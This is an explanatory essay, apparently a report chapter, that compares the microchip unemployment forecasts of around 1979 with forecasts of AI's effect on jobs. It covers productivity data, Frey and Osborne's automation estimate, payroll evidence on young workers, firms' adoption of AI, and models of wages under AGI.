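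Firms must also pass their savings on to customers. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) points out that whether they do depends on competition, and David had explained one reason in 1981. A firm with little competition sets its price by the cost of making one more unit. Replacing clerks in its head office does not change that cost, so the firm can keep the old price and take the saving as profit. David suspected that computers would save mostly this kind of labour, and that firms would be more likely to keep the savings when demand was weak.

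The elasticity can also change, since a household that buys its first television when the price falls may not want a third. Demand also depends on income. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that as families become richer, they do not necessarily buy more cars or fridges, but they are likely to want more health care. Hospital jobs can therefore grow even if treatment does not become cheaper.

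The formula's last assumption is that people do the extra work that higher sales create. This was reasonable for the microchip, since a word processor could not fill a secretarial vacancy. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems can fill vacancies. When the elasticity is 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although the formula gives more jobs at that level. It rises by only 0.7 points when the elasticity is 4.

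### Why computers were slow to raise productivity

Slow productivity growth had been evidence against the pessimists in the late 1970s, and it continued as computers spread in the 1980s. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had served on the 1966 automation commission, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In the sentence before it, which Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, he observed that what felt like a technological revolution had coincided with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

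The slowdown continued for years after he wrote. On the figures available at the time, American output per hour grew by about 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 per cent from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8 per cent from 1988 to 1996 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). Meanwhile, computers' share of American business investment in equipment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 per cent in 1996 (*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, Issues in Science and Technology).

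One explanation is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to make much difference, which Triplett (1999) discusses in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of national income between 1987 and 1993, and software about 0.7 per cent. The amount in use grew by about 17 and 15 per cent a year. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives the contribution to economic growth:

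0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 = about 0.26 percentage points a year.

This helps explain why computers did not speed up growth, but not why growth had slowed. Others thought statisticians were missing real improvements, such as being able to book a flight at any hour. That would make the productivity figures too low, but it would not support the job forecasts, because better service from the same number of staff does not put anyone out of work.

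David favoured a third explanation, which was that firms need decades to reorganise around a new general-purpose technology. He compared computers with electric motors:

| Electric motors' share of mechanical power in American factories | Computers' share of the services that American firms got from their equipment |
|---|---|
| 1899: about 5% | 1985: 4.9% |
| 1904: about 11% | 1990: 13.8% |
| 1920s: over 50% | 1992: 18.4% |

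Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of factory power until about forty years later. At first many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange the factory around the flow of work. Manufacturing productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s.

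Offices also bought machines before they reorganised. In the mid-1980s personal computers displaced dedicated word processors, and people used the new computers to produce better-looking reports and do new kinds of analysis. David thought these uses did little to change how groups worked together. They also help explain why forecasters who assumed typists would work five times as fast overestimated how many office jobs would be lost.

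The comparison is loose because the computer figures, unlike the motor figures, allow for improvements in quality. But David's cautious expectation of a recovery was right for a time. American productivity growth roughly doubled between 1995 and 2004, then slowed again. Many economists credited computers with much of the increase. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent in 2000, during this period of faster productivity growth.

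In manufacturing, however, Acemoglu and colleagues found that output in the industries that used computers most fell relative to other industries, and employment fell even faster. Where productivity rose, customers did not buy enough extra output to protect the jobs, which is the formula's result when the elasticity is below one. Foreign competition may also have reduced those industries' sales.

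### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

The pessimists could also argue that their forecasts were self-defeating, meaning that people heard them and acted in ways that stopped them from coming true. A flood warning is not wrong if the town builds a wall in time. This defence requires evidence that governments or firms acted on the microchip warnings and did enough to change the outcome.

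British ministers subsidised chips, and every secondary school had a computer by 1982. The Conservative pamphlet had asked for £100 million to put computers in schools within three years. The government spent far less, but Computer Weekly says the pamphlet helped bring about the programme.

Jenkins and Sherman estimated that adopting the chip would save half a million jobs at most, and their forecast of five million unemployed already assumed that Britain would adopt it. Promoting microchips therefore cannot explain much of the gap between that forecast and the two million people unemployed in 1990.

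Britain adopted few of the remedies that the pessimists thought essential. It did not introduce a much shorter working week or pay the unemployed an average wage, and education spending did not double by the mid-1980s, as Stonier had urged. The government did put several hundred thousand school leavers a year on training schemes, which lowered the unemployment count, but it was responding mainly to the recession. It did not retrain the three to five million workers who, according to the Conservative pamphlet, would need new skills within a decade.

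Other countries provide a rough comparison. The United States had little national debate about the microchip and no programme to share out work, yet employment grew by tens of millions. France took the warnings more seriously, shortened working hours and retired people early, and had higher unemployment than the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, but if acting on the warnings had been the main thing preventing mass unemployment, one would expect France to have had the lower rate.

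Governments did not protect jobs by slowing the technology down, either. Page and colleagues found that most analysts thought delay would make a country less competitive, and that political leaders had rejected it and subsidised microelectronics instead. If the chip had been destroying jobs as fast as the pessimists believed, those subsidies should have made the losses come sooner.

David described another way mass displacement could limit itself. If many firms replaced workers at once, wages would fall and there would be less reason to buy labour-saving machines. Unemployed people would also spend less, so firms would have less reason to expand. A shortage of programmers and engineers would slow installation further. But most of these effects begin only after many people have lost their jobs. They could have kept technological unemployment from growing, but they cannot explain why British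 factory managers attributed so few job losses to microchips.

The defence is more convincing for narrower warnings, such as the one that led New York's newspaper printers to bargain for lifetime job guarantees. Their trade disappeared as predicted, but without mass dismissals.

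## Which of these errors are forecasts about AI and jobs repeating?

People who forecast AI's effect on jobs still often treat jobs that AI could affect as jobs it will eliminate, and those who make the most alarming forecasts still assume that firms will adopt the technology within a few years. Blaming technology for a recession has been less of a problem so far, because the present alarm began while unemployment was low. Researchers also have monthly payroll records of a kind unavailable in 1979. By mid-2026, these showed fewer young people in some office jobs but no general loss of work.

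### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Between the microchip debate and the current one, the most quoted forecast was that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk from computers. It came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each job.
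2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.
3. They chose nine O*NET measures of things they expected machines to find hard, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical program learned how these measures differed between the 1s and the 0s, and then gave all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
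4. They added up everyone who worked in an occupation with a probability above 0.7.

The program gives each occupation a score, f, and converts it with the formula

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, 0.85 gives 70 per cent and 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Raising an occupation's score from 0.84 to 0.86 therefore adds its whole workforce to the headline figure.

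Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the labelled occupations and comparing its scores for the other half with their labels. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it scored the first higher about 89 per cent of the time. This meant that the labels were consistent with the nine measures, but it was not evidence that the labels were right.

Frey and Osborne's method is much like Barron and Curnow's 1979 method. Both pairs relied on the opinions of people who knew the technology, sorted occupations by risk, and left out any rise in demand. Barron and Curnow judged 240 occupations, whereas Frey and Osborne judged 70 and used a program to extend those judgments to the rest, so one wrong label could affect many other occupations.

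Barron and Curnow also counted differently from Frey and Osborne. They assumed that even the riskiest occupations would lose at most half of their jobs. Their pessimistic factors remove 850,000 jobs, or 21 per cent, in the earlier example of four groups with a million workers each. If the high-risk and medium-risk groups both pass Frey and Osborne's cut-off, their rule counts every job in both groups as at risk, which is two million jobs, or 50 per cent. The counting rule alone can therefore more than double the result.

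Like Nora and Minc, Frey and Osborne declined to make a forecast but encouraged readers to infer one. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and gave the horizon as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But they also suggested reading their probabilities as a rough timeline, in which the occupations with the highest probabilities would be automated relatively soon.

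### What happened to the jobs at risk

Two Australian economists, Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the 47 per cent depended heavily on the cut-off. They recalculated the share of American employees at high risk for different values:

| Cut-off probability | Employees at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Some of the labels also looked wrong. Frey and Osborne's group had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising on what the accounts mean. Frey and Osborne had told the group to assume that data would be available, which ignored the work of collecting it. The program even gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need more manual dexterity, though Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to automation.

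Melanie Arntz and colleagues used workers' reports of their tasks and put only 9 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation. People often quote this as a correction to higher estimates, but Coelli and Borland thought much of the difference came from the study's cruder data, which grouped all occupations into 39 categories.

Coelli and Borland then compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the change in each occupation's employment between 2013 and 2018. As the ranking implied, employment grew more slowly in the high-risk occupations, by about 7 per cent against 11 per cent in the others, although one of them, personal care aides, nearly doubled to more than two million people. An older measure, whether the work is routine, explained growth better. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent, and the other broad groups by 11 or 12 per cent. The split between routine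 and other work explained about 8 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained about 2 per cent, and added nothing measurable once the routine split was included.

The Washington think tank ITIF repeated the exercise in 2022, and its paper *Oops* found a correlation of only 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses up to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk list, had grown by 16 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, had fallen by 9 per cent. But ITIF described the 47 per cent figure as a forecast of jobs that technology would eliminate, so its findings mainly refuted that retelling of the figure, not the original estimate.

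Also in 2022, Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that popular books on automation had used as examples, including truck drivers, cashiers, lawyers and translators. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs. Employment of translators rose by 49 per cent despite machine translation. Employment fell by 51 per cent for telemarketers and 41 per cent for computer programmers, but both occupations had already shrunk by more than 30 per cent in the previous decade, before the advances in AI that the books described.

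Handel also calculated that for 47 per cent of jobs to disappear in 20 years, the average occupation would have to shrink by more than a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 9 per cent of jobs were in occupations that shrank by at least a quarter per decade.

Handel added in his slides, *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, that the bureau's ordinary projections had predicted the growth of Frey and Osborne's three risk groups better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities had. He was defending his employer's work, but the comparison is fair because Frey and Osborne had used the bureau's employment figures and ignored its projections.

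Frey and Osborne's claim can't be tested, because it was about what machines could do and had no firm date. The version most people heard, that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, has been wrong so far. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and almost 160 million in 2025.

None of these checks can show what newer AI will do. Handel's employment figures stop before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers and thought professional work was fairly safe. Researchers who estimate exposure to language models now rank many graduate jobs among the most exposed. If the ranking can change that much within ten years, an exposure score is an uncertain guide to choosing a career.

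### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). He also said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent.

It is hard to reconcile the forecast's loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs with its unemployment rate of 10 to 20 per cent. About 4.2 per cent of the American labour force was unemployed at the time, or seven million people out of 170 million. Reaching even 10 per cent would take another ten million. Halving entry-level white-collar jobs would put that many people out of work only if there were 20 million such jobs. Americans under 25 hold about 20 million jobs of all kinds. Unemployment of 20 per cent would need 27 million more people out of work.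 The forecast therefore implies large losses among experienced workers too, or in other kinds of work.

Like Jenkins and Sherman, Amodei published no method. What he sees at his own company may have influenced his forecast. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic's economists in which more than half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030. Only 5 per cent of American workers expected this of their own jobs. Among people who used AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of the public said it cut the time needed for a suitable task by at least three quarters.

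The staff may be better informed, but their work suits the technology unusually well, as electronic tills did in 1975. ASTMS went wrong by generalising from cases like that to the whole economy. Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment in general.

Other company heads disagree with Amodei. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. He called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" and argued that AI increases the demand for labour, but gave no figure. Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Sam Altman of OpenAI has admitted that he expected more displacement by now.

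Economists have been more careful and often vaguer. Hundreds of them signed a letter in July 2026 saying that institutions "must act now", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They wrote that AI might become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could put many people out of work, a forecast too vague to score. In August 2025, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI, if widely adopted, would displace 6 or 7 per cent of American workers over about a decade and raise unemployment by half a percentage point while those workers looked for new jobs.

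| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Horizon | Conditions | Errors of 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go; unemployment of 10 to 20% | Five years | "Could" | Assumes fast diffusion; may extend one firm's case |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2025 | 6 to 7% of workers displaced; unemployment up half a point for a time | About ten years | Firms adopt AI widely | Avoids most, including exposure as displacement |
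| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2025 | Total employment grows by about 3% | 2034 | Full employment in the final year | Avoids most, but rules out mass unemployment by assumption |
| Fink, BlackRock | 2026 | Highest graduate unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | "Could"; no recession needed | Assumes fast diffusion; keeps recession separate |
| Huang, Nvidia | 2026 | AI increases demand for labour | None | None | Allows for demand, but gives no figure |
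| Economists' letter | July 2026 | Many people could lose their work | Ten years | AI becomes far more powerful | Gives no figure to check |
| Anthropic staff, median answer | October 2026 | AI can do at least 80% of their current work | 2030 | Capability only | None, unless others read it as job losses |

Few of these forecasters gave a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects probabilities from a regular panel of AI experts and economists. In its first results, published in 2025, the experts on average gave a 23 per cent chance that progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer, and a 28 per cent chance that it would best match a slow one. They also expected workers to use generative AI for 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. Researchers will be able to score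 these answers, which is an improvement on Hines's "possibility" of five million unemployed. But the answers cover only AI's capability and use, so a reader interested in jobs still has to guess what employers will do with the time they save.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their earlier study with records to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They followed a fixed group of firms together employing between 3.5 and 5 million people, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

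Overall employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81,

so employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent below where it would be had it kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

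Only about half of the 21-point difference is a fall in the number of young people employed. The rest is jobs that would exist if exposed occupations had grown like the others, and nobody knows whether those occupations would have. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more people leaving. Nora and Minc described the same forgone hiring in French banks, and researchers later found it where German factories installed robots.

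The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. In occupations where they use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and programmers, so a slump in the technology industry probably doesn't explain it.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. It is also larger in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms, than in national surveys. They also found that women are more exposed than men on average, which resembles the mistaken 1979 forecast that women would lose most.

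Results from elsewhere are mixed:

- In France, employers cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026. Fewer contracts ended, too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from that at other firms.
- In Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of every private-sector job. Between October 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 per cent in the least exposed, which is hardly a difference.
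- At the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found that exposure went with falling employment only among younger workers. They thought this had raised overall American unemployment only slightly.
- The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

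Fink's worry about the graduates of 2026 can already be checked. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

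This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. When a graduate who can't get a software job works in a shop instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. The household survey is also too imprecise to detect small changes in small groups, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. A modest effect on which jobs young people get is consistent with both studies, though the Norwegian figures suggest that it is not happening everywhere.

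Extending the trends in the payroll figures also gives a naive forecast to compare with Amodei's. The gap for young workers grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. If it keeps widening at that pace, it will reach about 36 per cent in May 2030. If the number of young people in exposed jobs keeps falling as it has since late 2022, it will by then be a little over 20 per cent below its late-2022 level. Either outcome would mean serious trouble for people leaving college, but the decline would have to speed up a great deal to eliminate half of entry-level jobs, as Amodei forecast.

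### What workers and firms report

Few Americans think they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers carried out that summer for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion.

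Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people. The same share of the whole workforce would mean about five million lost jobs, at a time when American employers were laying off or dismissing around 20 million people a year for all reasons. People may also be wrong about why they lost a job, and the figure leaves out those who were never hired in the first place.

When the Census Bureau surveyed firms between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it and 95.7 per cent reported no change, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The answers two years earlier were almost the same.

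Only about 18 per cent of these firms used AI, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. If those users account for all of the reported changes, roughly 13 per cent of them gained jobs and 11 per cent lost jobs. Among British factories using microelectronics in the mid-1980s, 8 per cent gained jobs and 18 per cent lost them. By this rough comparison, firms using AI have so far been more likely to gain jobs and less likely to lose them than factories using the chip were. But the Census survey, like the British one, counts firms instead of jobs and can miss hiring that firms decided against.

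### How fast firms are adopting AI

In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10 per cent, as Tabarrok recounts. The bureau then broadened the question to any business use, which raised the figure to 18 per cent. A year later the share was about a quarter overall and above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

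The increase of about seven percentage points in that last year is close to the rate at which British factories took up microchips. The share using them rose from about 5 per cent in 1978 to nearly half in the mid-1980s, or roughly six points a year. The comparison is loose, because the Census figures include many very small firms and the British ones covered only manufacturing. Still, it does not support the idea that businesses are taking up AI many times faster than earlier technologies.

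Employees have adopted AI faster than their employers, but most use it lightly. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16 per cent used it daily. The effect on profits is also limited. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

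In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the extra spending that came from higher share prices. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". As in the 1970s, the lack of clear, large productivity gains counts against the view that machines are already replacing large numbers of people.

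In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan explain why AI's effects may stay slow. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate much AI research. But they argue that the pace of the transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between two kinds of task found in most jobs: those where someone can check the answer, such as writing code that must pass a test, and open-ended ones, such as deciding what a company should sell.

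Their argument resembles Paul David's about electric motors, and the figures from Gallup and McKinsey fit it well. The argument explains less about young workers. A firm has to reorganise before it can run a department with half the staff, but it can stop recruiting trainees as soon as a manager believes the current staff will cope. Hiring can therefore fall early because of what managers expect AI to do, even if they turn out to be wrong.

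The argument is also mainly about timing. Slow adoption delayed the loss of typists' and bank tellers' jobs but did not prevent it. Because the three researchers give no rate of change, only a very fast transformation would prove them wrong.

### Could a recession confuse the causes again?

The effect of AI on hiring has already been hard to separate from the effect of interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 per cent in mid-2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period. Technology firms, which had borrowed and hired heavily during the pandemic, cut their recruitment. Anyone who compared hiring before and after ChatGPT's release could have blamed AI for cuts caused by higher interest rates.

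Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Berger (2026) reports in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the American labour market as a whole was regaining momentum by September 2026. General weakness is therefore a poor explanation for what happened to young workers that year.

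Handel lists the automation scares of the 1930s, the 1950s and early 1960s, the 1980s and the 2010s, and argues that in each one people mistook a temporary downturn for a lasting effect of technology. The current alarm fits this pattern less well, since American unemployment was below 4 per cent when ChatGPT appeared. Fear of AI seems to come more from what people have seen the technology do than from a downturn.

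A downturn could still come, and AI might cause it without replacing any workers. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). In a survey of macroeconomists that month, the most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and that a collapse in AI spending would be the likely cause (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). The largest technology companies were planning to invest $500 billion more than in 2026.

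Furman's figures suggest that the direct damage would be small. If output fell by the full 0.6 per cent, unemployment would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, or half a million people, according to a common rule of thumb. Much of the lost spending would have gone to foreign suppliers. The greater danger is that losses would spread through lenders. The Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026).

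In such a recession many firms would probably say that AI had made their staff unnecessary, because that sounds better to shareholders than falling sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has already argued that firms used AI as an excuse for job cuts before it was good enough to do the work. He invests in AI, but the point is plausible. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two causes apart:

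| Evidence | If AI is replacing workers | If AI investment has collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Where jobs go first | Office jobs in which AI does whole tasks | Data centre construction, equipment makers, technology firms |
| Output per hour | Rises faster than before | Changes little or falls |
| Exposed occupations in firms with steady sales | Shrink | Hold up |
| Unemployment after spending recovers | Stays high | Falls |

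Recessions and automation can also eliminate jobs together. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the routine jobs the United States has lost since the 1980s disappeared in and around recessions, and that employers did not restore them in the recoveries. Firms had been able to manage with fewer clerks for years but dismissed them only when sales fell. If the same happens with AI, people will lose their jobs during a recession, and employers will not restore those jobs afterwards because of the technology. In the early 1980s nobody could see this pattern by occupation until years later, but the payroll records that researchers now update every month should show it within a year or two of a recovery.

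## Which errors could run the other way with advanced AI?

Someone who learned from the experience of 1979 to ignore warnings about automation could be too complacent about advanced AI. People kept their jobs after the microchip partly because machines could do only some kinds of work. If AI could do every kind, workers would lose that protection and labour's share of national income could fall towards zero, although wages might not collapse. No AI system could do all work by the end of 2026. But expert forecasters had recently underestimated AI's abilities more often than overestimated them, whereas the experts of the early 1980s expected too many robots.

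### Do the old reasons for calm still hold?

The forecasts of mass unemployment failed partly because machines could do only routine work, which protected people in less routine jobs. Today's language models learn from examples, so they can draft a contract or find a fault in a program without anyone stating the rules. Office workers have largely lost that protection, while cleaners and carers still have much of it because robots remain clumsy.

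Displaced workers also moved into new tasks, such as designing websites. A new task creates jobs only if employers need people to do it. Word processors could not design websites, but a firm that invents a new service in 2030 may give the work to AI from the first day.

Rising demand protected jobs in some industries, but only because employers hired people to do the extra work. If AI systems do that work instead, lower prices will create no jobs for people in those industries.

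Slow diffusion is the explanation most likely to apply to AI too, because firms still have to reorganise before they can use AI well. But it only delays job losses, as it did for bank tellers.

### If AI could do all the work

Pascual Restrepo, whose research on robots was described earlier, has worked out what would happen to pay in such an economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as knowing how to do all valuable work with computers. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. A newly created task therefore offers people no refuge, because computers can do that too. For any kind of work,

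work done = human labour + computing power used ÷ α,

where α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it, so firms eventually automate all of it. If all work is of this kind and all workers are alike, output ends up as

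output = A × (Q + αH),

where Q is the total computing power, H is the number of workers and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker adds as much as α units of computing power, so the wage is Aα. Labour's share of income is αH ÷ (Q + αH).

Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of computing power can replace each of them, and each unit produces £30,000 a year:

| Computing power | Output | Wage | Total wages | Labour's share |
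|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | £6 million | £30,000 | £3 million | 50% |
| 900 units | £30 million | £30,000 | £3 million | 10% |
| 9,900 units | £300 million | £30,000 | £3 million | 1% |

The wage can't rise above £30,000, because an employer would then use a computer. It doesn't fall to zero, because computing power is scarce, and an employer who uses a unit of it to replace a worker gives up £30,000 of output elsewhere. Better software need not lower the wage either. If engineers halve the computing power needed for every kind of work, replacing a worker takes half as much, but each unit produces twice as much elsewhere, so the limit on the wage stays at £30,000. A worker loses if the computing power needed for that worker's job falls faster than for other work.

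Firms may never automate some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported this as meaning that most work isn't important enough to replace. But the reason isn't very reassuring for workers, since so many people are available to do this work that their pay is below the cost of the computers.

Restrepo also argues that AGI can't lower total wages below their old level. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they earn more by staying in the AI economy, then as a group they are at least as well off as before. Individual workers can still lose income, and how suddenly they lose it depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a job gradually and workers can move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, pay can drop overnight when someone works out how to automate the last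 task in an occupation.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives a more pessimistic account of wages. It adds machines that replace workers (M) to the number of workers (L) and combines the total with other capital (K). Suppose output is √(K × (L + M)). If machines raise L + M fourfold and K stays the same, each worker's pay halves. In Restrepo's economy, pay doesn't fall because computers can also do the work of producing whatever else is scarce.

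The effect on wages also depends on how fast automation proceeds. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes wages as the result of a race between automation and the build-up of capital. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a first threshold and lowers it beyond that. Past a second threshold, wages stop growing and labour's share of income goes to zero.

A fall in labour's share of income therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effects on labour's share and on wages depend on how easily firms can substitute AI for people. Labour's share falls once the elasticity of substitution passes 1. Wages fall only once it passes one divided by physical capital's share of income, or about 3 if buildings and equipment earn a third of income. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and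 Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation would raise wages in all 12 rich countries they examined. But their data come from decades when machines still couldn't do most tasks without people.

### Scarce inputs, human preference and physical limits

Restrepo's reassurance about total wages assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and data centres could outbid it for both. Leontief's horses faced the same danger, because their work had to cover the cost of their oats. Restrepo replies that AI would also help to produce more energy and make better use of land. He calculates that even without those gains, wages and rents together would still rise, though that would not help a tenant who owns no land.

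Other people doubt that AI can replace the human touch. Restrepo answers that enough computing power can make up for its absence, and asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child much better medical care because a computer provided it. This argument is persuasive where people want a result, but less so where they are paying specifically for a person. For example, computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but spectators still follow human champions.

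This preference could protect labour's share of income if it were strong enough. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services that only humans could provide, and those services needed little besides labour, workers would receive about a fifth of all income however much computing power there was. Restrepo expects hospitality and live performances to be supplementary, so spending on them need not grow as fast as the economy. Nobody can yet tell whether people with much higher incomes would keep spending the same share on such services.

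Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage would not keep any bottleneck work for people. If only people did an essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded. The shortage would make the work so valuable that firms would eventually automate it too.

Physical limits may matter most in the next two decades. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing capacity would have to double another 15 to 22 times to match the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. This estimate is very rough, since AI already does some tasks with far less computing power than a brain has. But it suggests that people could keep most jobs for years after engineers learn how to automate all of them.

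### What AI agents could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of AI agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks involve software.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon was about five hours at the start of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold each year, so if the trend continues, models will be finishing ten-week tasks by late 2027.

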